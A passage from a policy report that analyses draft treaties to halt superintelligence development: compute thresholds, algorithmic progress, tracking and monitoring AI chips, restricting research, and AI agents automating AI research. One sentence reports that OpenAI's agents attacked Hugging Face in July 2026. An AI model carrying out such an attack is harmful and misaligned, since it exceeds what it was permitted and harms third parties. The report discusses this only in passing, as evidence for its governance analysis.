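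The highest figures come from comparing recent models directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier model's ability with less computing. The savings ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable because it found so few cases. A month after the MIRI draft came out, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a trend to the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and estimated savings of 16x to 60x a year. That is probably too high, since developers may have tuned the newer models to do well on the tests. But it includes gains from post-training, which the 2024 study mostly left out and which a treaty has to account for.

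Other evidence suggests that a capped run would improve more slowly than the frontier has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that better algorithms help large runs much more than small ones. The usual estimate of the gain is about 22,000x over ten years, or 2.7x a year, but the paper suggests that for runs of only 10^16 FLOP it could be just 20x, or about 1.35x a year. Those runs are a million times smaller than the Monitored Threshold, so the estimate does not show what rate to expect at the treaty's limits. The paper also traces most of the measured progress to two changes, the switch to the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If that is right, a limit could work for years and then suddenly become much less effective after another such change.

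The compute limit in MIRI's draft may be too high by the time anyone signs it, because algorithms will have improved. MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after publication. If algorithms became 3x more efficient each year, 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what took three to nine times as much compute when the limit was chosen. At 10x a year, it would achieve what took ten to a hundred times as much. Progress should slow once the agreement is in force, because the draft also restricts research and because nobody would be training new frontier models for others to imitate.

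A fixed limit on training compute would slow AI down even if nobody ever lowered it. Training compute for the largest models has grown about 5x a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and algorithms have improved 3x a year, for combined growth of about 15x. A fixed limit would leave only the 3x from better algorithms.

The drafts counter erosion by lowering the limits. Under the compute-cap draft, states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. That may not be often enough. If progress runs at 10x a year, a limit that was right at one meeting would be ten times too loose a year later. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study computing and AI regulation, to revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months. The MIRI draft lets its technical agency make urgent changes at once,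 subject to later approval.

Lowering the limit works only for a while. To keep pace with progress of 3x a year, states would have to cut the Strict Threshold from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. At 10x a year, they would have to do it in two. They would then have to police runs that take about a week on the largest set of chips the treaty leaves unmonitored. One commenter on MIRI's explanation thinks it possible that 10^20 FLOP is enough for ASI, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours. He concludes that any plan should avoid having to enforce such a limit. A compute limit can therefore work for several years, or perhaps only two or three, and after that the halt depends on how well states have held back research.

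### Is FLOP a good enough measure?

A common objection is that FLOP measures the computation used to train a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. A large model that predicts the weather is less dangerous than a smaller one that is good at hacking. Scholefield and colleagues cite the AI researcher Sara Hooker's argument that scaling laws are patterns observed so far and may not continue. The drafts' limits also don't count computation used for inference, which can make a model more capable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft may rely too heavily on AI continuing to need large training runs, and that the use of inference is an early sign that this is changing.

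A better measure than training compute is difficult to find. Parameter count roughly follows compute but is harder to monitor, and there is no standard way to measure the quality of data. The campaign group PauseAI would also cover any model that its developer expects to surpass GPT-4, though it admits that such abilities are hard to predict and that the rule may be hard to enforce.

Defenders of FLOP thresholds often say that a threshold only has to work as a first filter, picking out models for closer review. This is a better defence of a reporting rule than of a ban. Under a reporting rule, the developer of a harmless model that gets picked out loses some time on paperwork. Under a ban, the world loses the model unless officials grant an exemption. And if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, there may be no second check. The MIRI draft partly addresses this with its approved list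 of methods, which applies a second test to medium-sized runs, but it has nothing similar below 10^22 FLOP.

### A pause triggered by risk

The conditional treaty would use FLOP only to determine which models must be tested. AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold, for which Scholefield and colleagues do not propose a figure. Public evaluators with access to the inner workings of models above the threshold would test them at intervals during development. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk from loss of control or misuse, the country responsible would have to make the developer pause.

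This has advantages over a fixed ban. Negotiators would not have to guess how much computing is too much, developers could go ahead with harmless models, and governments that doubt the danger could join now, since they would give up little unless the institutes found a danger. The institutes would still have to lower the filter as algorithms improved, but setting it too low would do much less harm than setting a ban too low.

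It is hard to test whether an AI system is safe. The institutes can ask for a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. The American nuclear regulator, for comparison, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has similar data on superhuman AI. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the result considerably, and testers cannot think of every way a model might do harm.

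A bad result is also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti, who notes that a model is probably no help in making a weapon if it cannot answer questions about biology, but is not necessarily dangerous just because it can. He suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade a government to act, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial is harder to imagine for loss of control, because a fully convincing demonstration might itself cause the disaster.

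The proposal is ambiguous about who has to prove what. It says that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that it does. For many advanced models, evaluators will probably be unable to show either. If a pause is required whenever there is doubt, and no test can remove the doubt, the conditional treaty becomes a halt on every model above the filter. If development may continue despite doubt, a company could keep going until somebody proved the danger, which may be too late. Miotti and Wasil have argued elsewhere that developers should have to prove safety. The conditional treaty could adopt that rule, but it would then lose much of its appeal to governments that want AI development to continue.

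It is also unclear how much development would stop. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes the plan as a proposal "to pause AI" once its risks become unacceptable, but the paper's recommendations require a pause only for the model that failed. If one company's model proved dangerous, a competitor a few months behind and using the same methods could continue until its own test. The recommendations also don't cover copies of the failed model already in use. A stronger text would suspend all training of similar size or design after the first failure.

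National interest is a further problem. An institute may be able to get full access only to models developed in its own country, so other governments would have to accept its results. American and Chinese institutes would each be judging their own country's companies, while each government fears falling behind the other. Scholefield and colleagues want an international network of institutes to oversee the process, but leave it to each state to enforce a pause.

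### Putting "superintelligence" into law

Critics may also object that "superintelligence" is too vague to put in a treaty. The compute-cap draft defines it as AI that exceeds human performance in "most or all domains", which leaves unclear how many domains count as most. The MIRI draft deals with this problem as the book's draft does. It defines ASI by its ability to destroy humanity, and presumes that unauthorised development above the treaty's limits is an attempt to build ASI.

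Under that presumption, a prosecutor or inspector would need to prove only that a run was too large and had no permission. Other treaties also combine a broad purpose with a precise list. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals intended for purposes it does not permit, and lists particular chemicals that governments must declare. So the word's vagueness need not make the treaty unworkable.

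Under this presumption, however, a company that trained an oversized weather model without permission would formally be guilty of trying to build superintelligence. The draft does not say whether the company could rebut this. The omission matters because the same finding could help to justify military action under the draft's rules on Protective Actions. A fair version would let an accused state show that the model was harmless, perhaps after stopping the run.

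AI is also hard to define. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition may be too broad, since it could cover spellcheckers and image recognition. They kept it broad because a treaty limited to today's kind of machine learning would leave researchers free to look for another route to superintelligence.

### What stays legal

Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using models that exist when the agreement takes effect, including those above the Strict Threshold. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models as of mid-2025. They allow this because companies have published the parameters of many of them, and no government could find every copy. Preventing large changes to the models is more realistic. The compute-cap draft is much harsher because its ban on possession and use has no exception for older systems. Applied today, it would take away most of the leading chatbots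 and outlaw files that people have already downloaded.

The MIRI draft also treats narrow systems more leniently. The technical agency could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities it considers safe. An exemption could allow supervised training above 10^24 FLOP, or make approval the default in the monitored tier. Article IV of the draft that accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires a two-thirds vote of the governing council for each exemption. The compute-cap draft includes a promise to share the benefits of safe AI but exempts no narrow system above its limit.

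Exemptions will produce hard cases. A model for discovering drugs is an obvious candidate for exemption, but a developer might get the best results by starting from a large general model that can read papers and write code. The agency would then have to decide whether the result was a medical tool or a general AI with a medical purpose. The MIRI draft's test is whether the work advances "general cognitive capabilities", which gives officials wide discretion.

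The permission to keep running existing models has become the weakest part of the MIRI draft. When Scher and colleagues wrote it, they judged that AIs did not obviously seem capable enough for running them to bring superintelligence much closer. On that assumption, inspectors need only check that chips are not doing large-scale training, which is easier than checking what a model is working on. The models released since then are far stronger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Amodei wrote that September that AI systems were helping to build their successors. Scher and colleagues' current framework mainly covers training, but they say that once AI can substantially automate AI development, a treaty must also control inference, which would require more invasive measures.

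The draft also protects any model that exists on the day it takes effect, so companies would have a reason to finish their largest training runs while governments were still negotiating. States could remove that incentive by choosing an earlier cut-off date and allowing only models released before it. They could order companies to withdraw newer models that run only on the companies' own servers, but they could not recall models that anyone can download. States would have to monitor how people use large numbers of chips, or leave the downloadable models legal and accept that some of the AI research they wanted to stop will continue on them.

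## Finding and monitoring the chips

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the computers are. The drafts that limit computing therefore also control the supply of AI chips, which very few companies can make.

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the arithmetic. According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process that perhaps two or three factories can run. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet light machines those factories need to print circuits. AI chips also need a special fast memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). China is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too.

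Articles V to VII of the MIRI draft use these bottlenecks. States would find existing chips, move them into monitored facilities, track new ones from the factory, and check how all of them are being used. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Most include inspections and chip registries, but only the MIRI draft would gather the chips into monitored facilities.

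### The 16-chip limit

Article V covers every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building exceed the limit, and so does a single rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. Machines in different buildings count as one cluster if they work together on a task or are connected by a fast enough link. A cap on each cluster's total memory makes it harder to combine many small clusters into a large one.

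A training run needs fewer chips if the developer is willing to wait longer. An H100 does about 5 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, roughly half its nominal speed with 16-bit numbers. A run of *C* operations that lasts *t* seconds therefore needs *C* / (5 × 10^14 × *t*) chips. Sixteen chips would reach the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and the Strict Threshold of 10^24 in about four years. Scher and colleagues give half those times because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast.

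| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 2,000 years | Two servers |
| 230 | 100 days | 140 years | Very little |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 32 years | Cooling equipment like a supermarket's |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 3.2 years | Large cooling plant and a 10-megawatt power supply |
| 116,000 | 5 hours | 100 days | A huge building with its own power lines |

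A training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, needs about 116,000 chips to finish in 100 days. The chips would cost $3.6 billion at the 2025 price, and the site would be easy to see. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, needs about 230 chips to finish in the same time. These would cost about $7 million and fit in an ordinary building. Many companies and some individuals could afford them, so a treaty with that limit has to account for clusters of a few hundred chips.

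Higher limits are easier to police because the runs that exceed them need more chips. *A Narrow Path* prohibits training only above 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 230,000 chips running for 100 days, and requires a licence above 10^25 FLOP, or about 2,300 chips over the same period. But the 10^27 limit would be easier to enforce only because it permits runs a thousand times larger than the MIRI draft allows, and therefore much more of what the drafters fear.

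The 16-chip limit also makes the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models hard to enforce, because 16 unmonitored chips could reach it in about five months. Scher and colleagues accept that the chip limit might have to fall to eight, which would only double the time.

Better algorithms would make the task harder. If they improved threefold each year and states lowered the Strict Threshold to match, a 100-day run at the limit would need 77 chips after one year and 26 after two. Within two and a half years it would need only 16, the number anyone may keep at home.

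### Locating existing chips

States would first order every owner of a cluster above the limit to report it, and then compare the reports with the sales records of chip designers, server makers and distributors. Governments already have the power to demand such records. To find unreported chips, investigators could use satellite images, electricity data, undercover purchases, and interviews with people who build and repair data centres.

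Under Appendix D of the MIRI draft, authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to reach the rest. But Article V requires states to locate and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, so a state that followed the appendix's schedule would be in breach of the article for most of the two years. Drafters could fix this by putting the stages into the article. The risk during the wait is harder to fix, because a cluster of 900 chips might go unmonitored until day 100 and could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 26 days.

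Satellites can find big sites mainly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s use, and missed all four below that. Small sites are also hard to pick out in electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 chips.

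Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them, but that smaller sites are much harder to find. They base this threshold on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in a little over two days.

Public records reveal more about who owns the chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch identified the buildings that hold 15% of them and the companies that own 78%. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H100, a million chips could form more than 4,000 clusters, each able to reach the Strict Threshold in 100 days.

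Some of the missing chips were smuggled into China despite American export controls. Scher and colleagues estimate the number at between 100,000 and one million H100s. A treaty could help find smuggled chips in private hands. The Chinese government has little reason to enforce American rules today, but it would have good reason to enforce a treaty it had signed, and it could offer owners money and a legal way to keep using their chips. This would not help if the government itself wanted a secret reserve. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips when the owner is working to conceal them.

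Waiting for hidden chips to wear out would not help much either. Companies usually replace AI chips after a few years because better ones come out, not because the old ones have worn out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff had to replace only about 0.45% a year because of faults. Even if failures became several times more common with age, most of a hidden stockpile would still work ten years later.

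Because secret sites are so hard to find, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on detection. This makes sense for chips that haven't been made yet, but for those already sold, investigators have only old records and informants' reports.

### Moving chips into monitored sites

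Under the MIRI draft, large data centres would stay where they are and be open to inspectors. Clusters below 1,000 chips would mostly have to move to a shared facility, where their owners could keep using them over the internet. States would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction, since someone might repair them.

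Inspectors can already visit a building, count the chips and read their serial numbers. The American export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, does this on a small scale for chips sold abroad. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but expensive, and say the agency is short of money and uses outdated technology. Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the scheme used dummy servers with false labels to stand in for machines already sent to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works.

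A cheaper check is for inspectors to choose serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing, the chance that *n* requests include none of the missing chips is (1 − *f*)^*n*. If an owner with 10,000 registered chips has secretly moved 230 of them, about 130 requests would give inspectors a 95% chance of discovering it. Sampling from all 20.2 million chips in the world, regardless of owner, would take about 260,000 requests to give the same chance. Random checks can therefore catch a small diversion, but only if inspectors test each owner separately and the chips are already registered. No government yet runs such a scheme for AI chips.

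It may also be possible to verify a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for the newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a worldwide server network would cost at most $12.5 million a year, a trivial sum for the industry. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check.

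The method does not work while chips are in transit or in storage, and a capable opponent may be able to falsify the timings. It also cannot recover a stolen chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that such checks may discourage owners from reselling chips illegally but cannot stop a determined smuggler from taking them beyond the authorities' reach.

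### Tracking new production

New chips are the easiest to control. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each one from the factories that make its processor and memory through testing, packaging and assembly to its installation in a declared site. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Chip sales to countries outside the agreement would be refused by default, while sales between members would normally go ahead. The rules are stricter for chip-making machines because a country could build factories while it was a member, withdraw, and then produce chips for years. The whole Executive Council would have to approve even a sale of these machines between members. It could also limit the number of chips the world makes each year.

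Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today. Advanced factories are too large and complex to build in secret, and if tracking failed, states could halt production at the few that exist. Their conclusion depends on access to every relevant factory, including those in Taiwan and mainland China, and they leave out legal and political obstacles.

Governments have barely started tracking AI chips. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, was still recommending that the export agency track where American chips are sold. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains. They promised to cooperate against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).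 The signatories include the home countries of all three makers of high-bandwidth memory, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based. China did not sign either, and its foreign ministry criticised "closed, exclusive groupings" in response. Cooperation among the signatories could give officials practice in tracking chips, but a halt would need China to share the same records.

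### Telling training from ordinary use

Once chips are in a monitored site, inspectors have to check that they are running existing models and not training new ones. Article VII lets the Coalition Technical Body combine methods such as resident inspectors, cameras, electrical measurements and controls built into the chips. One simple method is to connect the chips with slow cables. Chips exchange far more data when training a large model than when running one, so slow cables can make large training runs impractical while still allowing ordinary use.

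Electrical measurements are promising because inspectors can take them without trusting the owner's software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip, recorded the current during permitted work, and trained a detector to flag anything that looked different. The detector caught all 188 episodes of AI training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

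That result is impressive, but it comes from one chip and a small model. If every chip in a data centre of 100,000 gave false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 an hour. The test produced only one false alarm, which is too few to estimate a rate from. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips changing their behaviour together, since a large run uses many at once. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a real data centre. The method also relies on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work.

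A meter on the whole site would be cheaper than a sensor on every chip. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) present software that tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They found that operators could sometimes disguise a run, but the most effective disguise would require much more computing to get the same result.

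All the data came from a simulation in which the main training run used 90% of the power available for AI, much like a company using a whole data centre to train a frontier model. The simulation does not show that a meter could detect a run on 230 chips in a site of 10,000, where it would use about 2% of the power. With a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would probably need sensors closer to the chips.

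Some training is also hard to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model may produce many answers before developers' software adjusts its parameters, so much of the computing is inference, as in ordinary use. To detect such training, inspectors may need to know what the chips calculated as well as how much power they used.

They could ask the owner to declare every job, then repeat a random sample to see whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would record a coded fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a cluster, so the owner could not invent a false history later. The gateway is still a schematic design. Amodo, an engineering firm with a commercial interest in the technology, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system for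 repeating jobs.

Controls inside the chips are further along in some ways. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research group FAR.AI, some AI chips can already prove that nobody has tampered with the software they are running. It is unclear whether these controls could withstand a government that owns the chips and has years to attack them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls able to withstand competent states would take two to five years to develop, and they had seen little progress by late 2025.

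Until these tools are ready, the MIRI draft relies on human inspectors. If they cannot be sure what a set of chips is doing, Article VII requires the owner to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a reliable last resort, and technically they are right, because inspectors can easily see whether a data centre has power. But a treaty signed today would require either inspectors at every monitored site or the shutdown of many computers doing harmless work.

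### Many small sites and home computers

Developers could try to train a model across many small clusters, each within the 16-chip limit. Fifteen groups of 16 would have enough chips to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days, though slow connections between them would probably lengthen the run. Article V prohibits this by treating chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and a separate article restricts research on training methods that could escape monitoring. The groups would be hard to detect because each could look like any small firm's servers. Scher and colleagues propose that states watch for people who buy many chips in small lots. This might stop careless buyers, but it would be much less reliable against a government or a well-funded company.

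Better consumer hardware is more worrying in the long run. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming processors out of their analysis, and the MIRI draft covers them only when someone assembles enough of them. If home computers become more powerful while algorithms need less computing, dangerous training could eventually move to machines that millions of people own. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those machines, and say it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting research on both algorithms and chips before that happens. There is no good alternative, because the system depends on dangerous training needing unusual equipment.

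### Secrets and costs

Data centres hold trade secrets, customers' private data and, in some cases, military information, so a government may refuse to let a rival's inspectors in. The MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less foreign access at sensitive sites. Power meters can show that training is happening without revealing the model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) proposes using limited-purpose devices to collect evidence at each site and a data centre that both sides have checked to analyse it without exposing the underlying data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), a Lawfare article, argues that such tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

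These designs answer the objection in principle, but each side would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with the devices, and neither has built the shared data centre. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint study by researchers from the two countries, examines what their governments could verify. Military sites will remain the hardest case, since a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so where it could most plausibly refuse access.

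The objection about cost to industry is harder to answer. Companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, partly because they expect to train better models in them. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would hurt the industry and financial markets. They reply that owners could keep their chips and earn money by running existing models, and that factories could keep making new chips. Governments could also buy chips from owners who did not want to move theirs. Buying all 20.2 million would cost about $630 billion at the 2025 price of an H100, but normally only owners of small clusters would need the offer.

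Compensation for the chips would not cover the profits that investors expected from future models. Better monitoring cannot recover those profits, because a halt is meant to prevent those models, but it can reduce the additional loss from switching off chips that are doing permitted work. Companies that expect a treaty therefore have a financial reason to install meters and secure cameras in the data centres they are building now, so that inspectors can check those sites on the treaty's first day instead of closing them.

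## Restricting research

The MIRI draft restricts research as well as training, because better algorithms make any limit on computing less effective. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think that chip controls alone would not be enough. They worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady progress that could eventually make home computers dangerous. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Some approach other than today's neural networks might also need so little computing that it would fall below the treaty's limits.

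Chip limits might still allow much of the research, even though researchers need chips for their experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 methods used in pre-training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much computing their inventors needed. About half of the methods could have been developed under either a cap of eight H100 chips or a cap on total operations equal to the training of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 could repeat in about a day.

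These figures probably understate the computing involved, because papers leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in big ones. Requirements are also growing, and if the trend in Barnett's data continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Chip limits would then slow research more than they would have in the past. But Barnett warns that researchers short of chips would look for methods that need few of them, which is the kind of progress that most threatens a treaty.

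*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also concludes that chip controls cannot stop progress, citing DeepSeek-V3, whose developers came close to the frontier with restricted hardware. It notes that governments rarely try to monitor research on algorithms, largely because of the political and practical difficulties.

### What Articles VIII and IX would forbid

Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four fields:

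- training methods that make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to develop
- decentralised training that could take place outside monitored sites, and methods designed to evade the computing limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Better chips are a problem partly because they let a data centre use less electricity, which makes it easier to hide. States could later restrict research in other fields, such as brain-inspired AI, if those fields began to look like a route to superintelligence.

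A division of the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical agency, would classify this work as controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research, but their government would monitor it and let the division review it. States could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. The list of forbidden help is long because a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and Scher and colleagues want each of those governments to be responsible for its part.

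The article explicitly permits research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the work does not make AI more capable in general.

Under Article IX, each state must create a domestic agency for these rules or assign them to an existing one. Its staff would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules to them and punish violations. They would also run a secure system for scientists who accidentally make a prohibited discovery. The draft does not set the penalties, but Scher and colleagues suggest states might explore treating deliberate attempts to build ASI as a crime against humanity.

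Neither article specifies which research would be controlled and which prohibited, nor does Scher's 2026 paper. The choice affects how easily inspectors can check compliance, because it is easier to tell whether someone is training a model than whether a new method is a "significant" improvement.

### Checking on researchers

Scher lists 28 ways to verify a research ban. At companies that have declared themselves, software could screen code and experiment logs for forbidden methods and report only the violations, which would keep trade secrets private. Auditors could work there full time, as American inspectors have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in any training code run on monitored clusters. A secret team might still invent a method on its own chips, but using it in the largest data centres would risk exposure.

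Finding a secret team is harder, because research needs relatively few chips, and nothing else in it except data centres takes up much physical space. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective methods. Article X would void confidentiality agreements that stop employees from reporting violations, and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. As a model for financial rewards, Scher cites the American securities regulator's programme, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft leaves out such rewards because governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their own country.

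The draft would also have American and Chinese officials interview researchers, and the researcher's home state could supervise to prevent misconduct. This is a flaw, because a scientist in a secret government programme would have to answer in front of his employer. The UN Security Council tried to avoid this problem in Iraq in 2002, when Resolution 1441 demanded interviews without Iraqi officials present. A halt treaty would need a similar clause.

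Restricting research is more practical if there are few people to watch. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. The published contributor lists for six leading models total 2,708 names, which they raised to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no list. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. At the low end, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

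These counts mostly cover people who build frontier models at companies with plenty of chips. The people who could find a more efficient method on eight chips are probably more numerous and more scattered. DeepSeek's own staff developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and university researchers produced several of the other methods in his catalogue. A government that watched only the leading companies' employees would miss such people.

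Scher guesses that outlawing frontier research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative, and it assumes that people, rather than AI systems, do the research.

### When AI does the research

In a report of 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents handled 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said in September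 that it had an "automated research intern" and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI produced these figures itself and warns that some of the improvement may come from researchers giving the agents different tasks. The figures also measure work that people have chosen and defined. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that humans at the company still set priorities and assess results.

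People also still come up with most of the important ideas, though this may soon change. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some of the researchers developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with the company's coding agent. One said that a person came up with the main idea, but that it worked well only after the agent suggested a change.

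METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3x to 3x, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown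 Calls* (2026).

The claim about scarce experts is therefore still plausible for the ideas behind new models, but already weak for the engineering that turns ideas into results. A small secret team with good agents could do work that once took a much larger one. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says restrictions on human researchers would be "far less effective" once AI systems can automate AI research. He notes that a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train may need only a few to run. Scher says a secret project now needs both experts and chips, but would need only chips once AI can automate the research.

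The 16 H100s that anyone may run unmonitored could host some AI research agents. The agents would have to share the chips with their experiments, which could slow them down considerably. The treaty's prospects depend heavily on how much a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research, which is an open question.

Automation would help inspectors in one way, because closely monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. On monitored chips, classifiers could search models' inputs and outputs for signs of forbidden research, although users might disguise it. Scher also suggests preventing anyone from building research-capable models, for instance by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data. That would not affect existing models. States could confine the strongest of these to monitored sites, but only if nobody had already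 stolen or released the files. Barnett says nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone.

### Nuclear secrets and Soviet scientists

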